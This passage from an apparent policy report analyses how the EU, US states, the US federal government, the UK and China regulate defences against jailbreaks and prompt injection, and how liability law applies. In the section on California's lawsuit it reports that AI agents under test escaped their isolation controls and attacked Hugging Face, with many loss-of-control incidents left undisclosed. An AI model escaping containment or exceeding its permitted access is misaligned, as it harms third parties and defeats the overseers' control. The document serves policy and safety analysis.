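The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the practical detail for Article 55. The Commission says its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15. Signing is voluntary, but a vendor that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects vendors to test and secure their models.

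The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text. It requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". What counts as sufficient depends on a procedure that the vendor largely designs:

1. The vendor defines levels of risk, mainly by what the model can do.
2. It describes the safeguards that each level calls for.
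3. It tests the model and its safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk.
4. It decides whether that risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case someone gets round the safeguards.

If the risk isn't acceptable, the vendor may not go ahead. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is the strongest rule about release in the Western texts. Its weakness is that the vendor decides by its own criteria whether the risk is acceptable. The vendor must, however, justify that decision in detail to the EU's AI Office when the model goes on sale, even if the rest of its report comes up to 15 business days later.

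The same rule could be very demanding for open-weight models, because it requires safeguards to suit the way the vendor distributes the model and explicitly mentions fine-tuning attacks. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can cheaply undo even durable safeguards. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, a vendor would struggle to justify publishing the weights.

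The rules on testing are more specific. Testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of the model as the attackers the vendor has in mind. Twenty business days is normally enough time for their work. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, which is close to what Bowen and colleagues recommend. Vendors must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions, one of which applies if the vendor searches early and finds nobody suitable.

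The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on capability tests, apart from negligible or harmless increases, and the vendor must know of no change in its safeguards that would materially increase the risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but a vendor may not know that a model's resistance has fallen until someone tests it. A vendor that hadn't tried persuasive requests on Fable 5.1, for example, would have missed the decline that Franco found.

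After release, vendors must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access for further research. Vendors can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for researchers than the non-disclosure agreements described earlier. But they protect evaluators whom a vendor admits, so someone who finds a jailbreak at home and emails the company, as Barton-Cooper did, may not benefit.

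The chapter sets no limit on false positives. One of its introductory principles encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but no specific commitment prohibits a vendor from blocking nearly all biology requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 at launch.

The chapter doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Vendors must tell the AI Office how a model should rank different kinds of instructions, so the Office will know that a user's request is supposed to outrank text in an email. Nothing specifically requires vendors to report how often the model gets this ranking wrong.

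### Enforcement since August 2026

Vendors have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2025, except for models already on the market by then, which have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a vendor to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a vendor up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the vendor broke the rules intentionally or negligently. That condition fits a duty of effort, since a vendor that took proper care shouldn't be fined just because an attack succeeded.

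The Commission's power to evaluate models may matter more than the fines, because a requirement like "sufficiently robust" has little force if only the vendor can check whether its model meets it. The Commission needs skilled staff to use this power. The Code's chairs urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit the way UK AISI does, with higher pay and faster hiring.

### California, New York and Illinois

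Three American states have nearly the same frontier AI safety law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York revised its RAISE Act in 2026. Illinois then enacted a law that uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

*California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outsiders to assess whether those safeguards work.

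None of the three laws mentions jailbreaks or prompt injection. Jailbreaks come in through the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
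- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

A jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent is clearly relevant to the first. Cyberattacks count only if nobody meaningfully supervises the model, so a criminal who uses a jailbroken model as an assistant and directs each step falls outside the definition, however much damage he does.

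The state laws also exclude information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a book or website. Getting the same information from another company's model doesn't count. This avoids a problem with Anthropic's severity scale, which rates a jailbreak as less severe if a rival's model with weak safeguards gives the same help.

How much a vendor must do depends mostly on what it has promised. If it commits in its framework to 1,000 hours of attacks before release and carries out only 100, it has broken the law. If it promises "appropriate testing", a prosecutor would have difficulty showing a violation. A vendor therefore takes on less legal risk by promising less. Some rules discourage this but don't set a minimum. A company must publish its reasons when it materially changes the framework, and it may not make misleading statements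 about catastrophic risk.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature agreed on changes, and the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027 without the ban. It adds detail about what vendors must publish, but not about how safe a model must be.

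The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mainly adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, when its framework duty also begins. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to all materials reasonably needed. The developer publishes the report with redactions. The audit would catch a company that promised 1,000 hours of testing and delivered 100. But the auditor only checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and doesn't have to attack the model, so a vendor with a weak framework could pass every year.

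Only the state's attorney general can seek the main penalties under these laws. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with framework duties and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum for that larger company would be about $300 million. The state penalties alone are therefore too small to change a large vendor's decision, though the publicity might.

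### The federal government

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026, ten days before the export control order that took Fable 5 offline. The June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It rules out a mandatory licence or advance approval for AI models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*.

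President Trump's AI executive order told agencies to design a voluntary system by August 1. Vendors would give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The test measures how capable a model is at cyber operations, which helps in choosing models to examine, but it doesn't measure how hard their safeguards are to bypass.

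On August 4, several vendors went to Washington to review a draft of the evaluation framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish it. The public doesn't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are, or who the "trusted partners" with early access will be, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a vendor could train its model to pass them. Secrecy about the rules is harder to justify, because a smaller vendor that wasn't at the meeting can't prepare for them and a customer can't tell what it means if a model has been through the review.

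The government's existing testing agreements with the main American vendors are also voluntary. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting CAISI examine unreleased models, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

The order does more about attackers, directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. This may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

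Congress has passed no law on how vendors must protect frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from the week of the executive order that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Such a law could strengthen or weaken vendors' duties, depending on what replaced the state rules. California's law already includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

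NIST also published a second draft of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. It recommends that vendors estimate in advance how people might misuse a model, have skilled testers try to get around its safeguards, release it only once they have the risk under control, and watch for misuse afterwards. The recommendations resemble the EU's Code, but vendors don't have to follow them. They could still be used in court as evidence of what a careful company would do.

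### Britain's code and its European standard

The British government published a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, later that year. The code is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

Unlike the EU's Code, it names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. It also covers ordinary products, not just the most capable models, and divides the work between the developers of a system and the businesses that operate it. Both should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which is close to David C's advice. Developers should test models before release and treat each major update as a new version that needs new security tests.

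The email firm could get more practical help from this document than from any of the laws. It could also make the specification binding by writing it into its contract with the vendor. But the code sets no pass mark, so the two companies would still have to agree on how much testing is enough.

### China's percentages

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must follow rules that the government issued in 2023. To show that a service is safe, they use a standard called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which a national committee published in 2024 and which became a national standard in 2025. It has three numerical tests:

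| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These are duties of result, and the last two limit both kinds of mistake, so a service can't pass by refusing everything. The Western texts lack this safeguard. The listed risks include discrimination and privacy violations, but also content that conflicts with "core socialist values", so the standard enforces political censorship as well as safety. The method would work equally well with a list limited to weapons and cyberattacks.

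The percentages measure how a service responds to a prepared set of questions, so they show little about how it would respond to an attacker who keeps changing a request until it works. The MLCommons results described earlier show that a model's answers to plain questions can poorly predict how it behaves under attack.

### The rules compared

| Text | Whom it binds | Attacks it covers | Kind of duty | Proof required | Largest penalty |
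|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Vendors of the most capable models | Jailbreaks, named in the Code; injection only if the risk is systemic | Effort | Adversarial tests, usually outside evaluation, report to the AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Injection; jailbreaks less clearly | Effort | Documents showing that the system complies | 3% of turnover or €15 million, usually whichever is higher |
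| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Jailbreaks that could lead to catastrophe; neither attack named | Effort, largely as the vendor defines it | Published framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
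| US executive order of June 2026 | No vendor, unless it volunteers | Neither; tests hacking ability | None | Classified government testing | None |
| NIST draft guidance | Nobody | Jailbreaks and other misuse | Effort, recommended | Tests of safeguards before release | None |
| UK code and ETSI specification | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Injection, named; jailbreaks through general testing | Effort, recommended | Security tests before release | None |
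| China's standard | Services open to the public in China | Forbidden answers, with or without an attack | Result, on fixed tests | Three percentages | Suspension of the service |

### A jailbreak one week after release

Suppose a vendor with $10 billion in revenue releases a hosted model in March 2027, after outside experts have spent 20 business days attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak. A week later, a researcher publishes one that gets detailed answers about chemical weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it to cause harm.

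The jailbreak alone doesn't put the vendor in breach of any text in the table. But in the EU, the vendor has told the AI Office that the risk is acceptable, and that claim now looks doubtful. If the vendor has signed the Code, it must reassess the risk and update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". If the risk is no longer acceptable, it must strengthen the safeguards and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. It could face a fine if it did nothing, or if its tests had been careless from the start.

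In California and New York, a vendor must do what its own framework promises. A promise to fix serious jailbreaks within a week is therefore legally binding, but a vendor whose framework doesn't mention repairs has no clear deadline. Vendors also have no duty to tell the state about a published jailbreak that nobody has used, because a "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm. Illinois's framework requirement has not yet taken effect.

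In China, the service could still meet all three percentages, but the 2023 rules require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the service producing it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. US federal law imposes no specific duty here, although the government showed in June 2026 that it can use export controls when it considers a jailbreak serious enough.

Suppose someone uses the jailbreak to make a weapon that injures 60 people. The vendor must report this to New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, and to California within 15 days of discovering it. The Code allows 15 days for serious injuries and 10 days if anyone has died. If the weapon injures 40 people instead, the vendor can argue that it does not have to report the incident to either state, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people.

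The state laws therefore require a report only after a disaster, though a warning about the jailbreak beforehand would be more useful. A better rule would require vendors to report a confirmed universal jailbreak for weapons within a few days, whether or not anyone has used it. Anthropic has already promised the US government something similar for "significant" jailbreaks. A law would have to define severity, but for weapons the definition could be quite simple.

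The result is different for a prompt injection. Suppose planted emails cause assistants built on the model to leak the mail of 10,000 customers. The Code gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" that their model led to, and this leak might count as one. The state laws almost certainly don't apply, since the damage would have to exceed $1 billion. The email firm may have to report the leak under data protection law even if the model was at fault. That is a fair way to protect customers, but it gives the vendor no reason to improve the model.

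### Should the law set a number?

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that everyone knows in advance what the law requires. A vendor can test its model and release it once it passes, without fearing that officials will later apply a stricter standard. A fixed threshold is also easier to enforce. A regulator only has to run the test to enforce a limit of 1%, whereas to punish a vendor for safeguards that weren't "sufficiently robust", it must show that the judgement of a vendor who knows far more about the model was wrong.

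A numerical requirement for model behavior would also stop vendors from lowering their legal risk by writing vague frameworks. The laws contain numbers such as 10²⁶ operations, 72 hours and 50 injuries, but only China's standard sets numbers for how the model itself behaves.

Choosing the test is the biggest difficulty. Google's specially trained Gemini model would have met a 60% limit on successful attacks in the email scenario but exceeded it in the calendar scenario. The law would have to specify the forbidden requests, the attackers' skill and tools, the number of attempts and what counts as a harmful answer. It would also need different limits for different dangers, since an error rate that is tolerable for insults would be far too high for nerve agents.

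Numbers in statutes also go out of date. The Code's chairs warned that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, could cover hundreds within a few years. If a statute limited attack success, the same score would gradually mean less as vendors learned to pass the test and attackers moved on to new methods. OpenAI already describes the commonly used robustness tests as saturated.

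Chance also affects whether a service passes a test. China's standard allows a service to answer at most 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse. A service that refuses 93% of such questions in the long run would still pass about one time in ten, and one that refuses 96% would fail about 15% of the time. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance but cost more, especially if people have to carry out the attacks.

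Most of these objections apply to writing the number into a statute, where it is hard to change. A standards body could set the number instead and revise it every year, with secret test questions and limits on both successful attacks and false positives. The AI Act already allows for this. A vendor that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of Article 55 that the standard covers, and under Article 15 the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks.

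Regulators don't yet have the data to choose a good limit, because vendors measure success in different ways. Regulators could start by requiring every large vendor to run the same tests, with repeated attempts, and publish the results and false positive rates. FAR.AI and Gray Swan already publish such comparisons, which weakens the objection vendors might raise that the results would show attackers which model is weakest.

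## Liability in court when a safeguard is bypassed

People harmed through a jailbroken or hijacked model can sue the vendor without waiting for a regulator to act, and a court then decides whether the vendor's safeguards were good enough. The early lawsuits over AI models have produced few rulings, and so far none on a jailbreak or a prompt injection, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about tugboats, medicines and anthrax.

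In the United States, most claims would rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The injured person must show that the vendor owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused an injury that the law compensates.

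Many ordinary attacks don't cause the kind of harm that a negligence claim requires. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and allows claims for purely financial loss or distress only in narrow circumstances. Someone who sends money to a fraudster after receiving a letter written with a jailbroken model would probably have no negligence claim against the vendor. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Until they do, negligence law matters most for the worst outcomes, such as deaths from a weapon.

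### Weighing a precaution against the risk

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. If the precaution makes the accident less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in probability.

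Suppose a vendor could add a classifier that costs $20 million a year to run and blocks harmless requests worth $10 million to the people making them, so B is $30 million. Without the classifier, there is a 1% chance each year that a jailbreak leads to an attack causing $5 billion in harm. With it, the chance is 0.2%. The classifier prevents an expected loss of 0.8% × $5 billion, or $40 million, so the vendor would be negligent to leave it out. A second classifier with the same burden might cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. That would prevent only $5 million in expected losses, so a careful vendor could do without it.

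This approach suits jailbreaks quite well because it counts false positives against a safeguard and doesn't demand perfection. But nobody knows P. If the first classifier is only half as effective as assumed, it prevents $20 million in losses and the vendor was right to leave it out. An attack success rate doesn't establish P, because it doesn't measure how often someone will try to build a weapon and succeed. Each side's experts would probably estimate P differently.

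Jurors may never see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

### A safer design

An injured person may also be able to claim that the product was defective. In California, the person must prove that the defendant supplied the product, that they suffered harm, and that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant then has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, how much that design would have cost, and what other disadvantages it would have had. Many other states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

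For a hosted model, the alternative design could be the same model with better classifiers. Anthropic's probe-based system was cheap to run and blocked few ordinary requests, so a vendor with nothing comparable would find it hard to argue that such a design was too expensive or made the product useless. It could more plausibly argue that the classifiers wouldn't have stopped the attack, and the injured person might need to test that attack on a similar system to prove otherwise.

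American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, a federal court in Florida treated an AI chatbot as one in 2025, and a Missouri appeals court did the same for a ride-hailing app. A California trial court refused to treat social media platforms as products but allowed negligence claims against them to continue.

Product liability also has gaps. It covers only products that a company sells or otherwise distributes, so it wouldn't apply if a thief stole a model's weights from the vendor and used them in an attack, and it probably wouldn't apply to open weights released without a commercial motive. It also fits some safeguards badly. If a vendor's staff ignore warnings about an account that has spent a week trying jailbreaks, they have been careless, but the model's design may not be defective. For these reasons, Ramakrishnan thinks product liability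 could supplement negligence but not replace it.

### Four defences

In a jailbreak case, the vendor can point out that the user misused the product. That will be true, but it is a weak defence if the vendor should have foreseen the misuse, and a vendor whose own safety framework discusses weapons can hardly call a request for weapons advice a surprise. (In an injection case the defence doesn't arise, because the user did nothing wrong.)

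The defence is much stronger for general skills. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner can break into a crypto wallet, and he doubts that the developer should pay for the theft. Courts often dismiss similar claims by ruling that the seller had no duty. Car dealers, for instance, don't have to check that their customers have valid driving licences. A sensible test for AI would be whether the vendor could have withheld the help without also withholding it from many honest users.

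A vendor may also argue that a criminal's free choice broke the chain of causation. Under American law, the crime doesn't excuse someone whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A vendor whose classifiers exist to keep weapons advice from terrorists is in a similar position. Courts are more lenient about ordinary objects. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2013 that merely possessing something legal but dangerous doesn't create automatic liability when another person uses it illegally.

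Factual causation could be harder for the injured person to prove. They must show that the vendor's carelessness made a difference, not just that the attacker used the model. If the vendor skipped a week of testing, for example, they may have to show that the testing would have revealed this jailbreak and that the attacker couldn't have got the same help from a rival's model. Courts sometimes relax the burden of proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

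A vendor that hosts its model may have logs of what the attacker asked, but there may be no record if the attacker used open weights. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a vendor worried about lawsuits a perverse reason to choose open weights, the riskier form of release.

When the harm comes through someone else's product, the vendor can blame the deployer. Courts have been sympathetic to companies that supply a sound component for another company's defective product, partly because suppliers can't insure against everything their customers might build. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that an AI vendor generally shouldn't be liable for risks that arise only from how a customer uses the model, unless the vendor failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations.

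That exception matters for prompt injection. If the email firm let its assistant write to anyone without a check, the vendor has a good defence if it warned that the model sometimes follows planted instructions. The defence is much weaker if the vendor advertised a perfect score in its own browser and left out worse results for other uses. A court can also find both companies at fault. A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

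Finally, the vendor can argue that no better design existed. The impossibility proofs do little to support this defence, because they rule out only a perfect design and the law requires a reasonable one. The defence is also hard to use if rivals' models withstood the same attacks, as two did in FAR.AI's comparison.

A vendor of open weights has a better case, since nobody knows how to make safeguards that survive determined fine-tuning. But the injured person can reply that a careful company would not have released the weights. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company's duty of care can include keeping a drug off the market if it is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that released a dangerous model and then told a jury it couldn't reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.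 He found no AI developer that had used this defense. The developers have all claimed that they took reasonable precautions.

### What rivals do

A plaintiff could cite FAR.AI's Minimal Standard to show what leading vendors already do. Falling short of common practice is usually evidence of negligence, but not proof. The vendor being sued might have used a different safeguard that worked as well, or a competitor might have achieved its low attack success rate with a model that refuses nearly every question about biology.

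Matching common practice doesn't guarantee a win either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Radios were cheap and the danger was obvious. The same reasoning could apply if every AI vendor neglected a safeguard as cheap as a probe.

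Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures go further for catastrophes. A developer that wrongfully caused one would face penalties or extra damages if it had omitted a specific precaution that even one comparable developer used, provided that the precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Its directors and officers could also be personally liable. This would stop vendors from all relaxing their safeguards together, since a single careful rival would maintain the standard. But a lawyer could cite a different precaution from each rival, which might push vendors to install all of them and cause more false positives.

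### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product even when it runs on the vendor's servers. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove that the vendor was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety, so a vendor that ignored its security duties under the AI Act would find it hard to argue that its product wasn't defective. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a plaintiff can't win just by showing that a rival's model was harder to jailbreak.

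The argument that a criminal caused the harm is weaker under the Directive than in America. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The Directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The model would still have to be defective, though, and one successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily mean that it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

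Under the state-of-the-art defence, manufacturers escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defence doesn't cover a defect that could have been discovered but not repaired. Every vendor knows that attackers can jailbreak models and plant instructions in emails, but a vendor might persuade a court that the real defect was a weakness to one particular technique that nobody had thought of. That argument wouldn't help against attacks that were already public.

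The defence also depends on what people learn while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A vendor controls a hosted model for as long as the service runs, so it can't rely on what was known on release day. It also can't argue that the defect appeared only after release if its own software update, or its failure to supply a necessary one, caused the defect.

A firm that builds on a model can also be a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the Directive. They would judge whether a change is substantial by both the computing power used and any new or greater risks, and would use the same test to decide who becomes a new provider under the AI Act. The email firm is responsible for its assistant whether or not it has substantially modified the model. The vendor supplies a component, so it can avoid liability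 if the defect came from the assistant's design or the firm's instructions.

The Directive will do little for most victims of prompt injection. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A customer might have a claim if planted text made an assistant delete family photographs, but the Directive wouldn't compensate the loss of privacy if the text made the assistant forward private letters to a stranger. For that, the customer would have to rely on contract or data protection law.

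### The lawsuits so far

Most current cases concern chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, not attacks. They matter here because they raise the questions of whether a model is a product, what counts as reasonable care, and how far a company must live up to its safety claims. So far, these cases have produced far more allegations than findings.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What a court has found |
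|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court, Florida) | A chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide | The chatbot is a product for these claims; no finding of fault before the parties agreed to settle |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (California, August 2025) | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | No known finding on liability |
| Florida v. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (June 2026) | Negligence, a defective product, public nuisance and deception | No known finding |
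| Eight states v. OpenAI (October 2026) | ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults | No known finding |
| California v. OpenAI (November 2026) | OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | None yet |

The *Garcia* ruling came when the court was deciding whether the case could go ahead. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether anyone had been careless.

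In *Raine*, the family also alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI maintains that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, that the model passed, and that the company took reasonable steps before and after release. It also alleges that the boy was already mentally ill. A negligence case like this can depend heavily on the vendor's internal test records.

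Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its CEO on ten counts, blaming the alleged harms on a "quest to win the AI arms race", according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated cases in October, with large identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits in the same week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

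California's case, filed on November 16, is the most relevant to safeguards. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have prevented this. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

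California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Product liability would be a poor fit because no outsider jailbroke or hijacked these models, and OpenAI hadn't sold them to anyone at Hugging Face. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

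The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

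If the deception claim succeeds, it could affect how vendors talk about jailbreaks. A company that advertised that its model had "no universal jailbreak" despite an internal report of one could be liable even if nobody had been hurt. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one misleading statement as a separate violation for each of a million users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

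### Whether the threat of a lawsuit makes vendors safer

Liability for damages gives vendors a reason to improve their safeguards, but fear of it can also keep them from looking for weaknesses, just as it may keep them from acknowledging researchers' reports. Suppose a vendor's own tester reports in March that a jailbreak works, the vendor schedules the repair for May, and an attacker uses the jailbreak in April. Because the vendor ran the test, there is now a report proving that it knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages.

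Ramakrishnan argues that makers of many dangerous products face this temptation, but that it is especially worrying for advanced AI because society depends on the developers to discover the risks. In other industries, regulators often force companies to test and disclose, but he considers current oversight of AI development too weak to do the same.

Liability still gives vendors a reason to test, because a record of careful testing is also their best evidence, as OpenAI's answer in *Raine* illustrates. A company that had tested nothing would make a terrible impression on a jury. This reason to test is strong for weaknesses a vendor can repair quickly, but weaker for those it can't repair, or can repair only by delaying a profitable release. Lawsuits can also uncover what companies would prefer to hide. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped to bring about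 car recalls, though that happens only after people have been hurt.

Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, wants tort law to be central to AI governance and favours strict liability for advanced AI. Under strict liability, a vendor would have to pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so evidence of carelessness would be less damaging. Ramakrishnan replies that punitive damages would still depend on what the vendor knew. Evidence that a model had caused harm would also become more damaging, because the vendor could no longer defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

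Neither rule works well when the possible harm exceeds the vendor's total assets. Ramakrishnan gives the hypothetical example of a vendor that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns are based on his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
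| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under Hand's comparison, the vendor should choose the comprehensive measures because they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones but prevent another $800 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, a vendor that cared only about money would choose the basic measures, because its costs and expected losses would total $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced measures and $205 million for the comprehensive ones.

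Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the vendor a significant incentive to do better, because a careful vendor can escape liability. That incentive is enough for the advanced measures if a court would accept them as reasonable, since $50 million is less than $60 million. It is too weak for the comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million even with complete protection from liability, so this vendor would rather be negligent and risk bankruptcy. He accepts that the problem remains severe under either rule.

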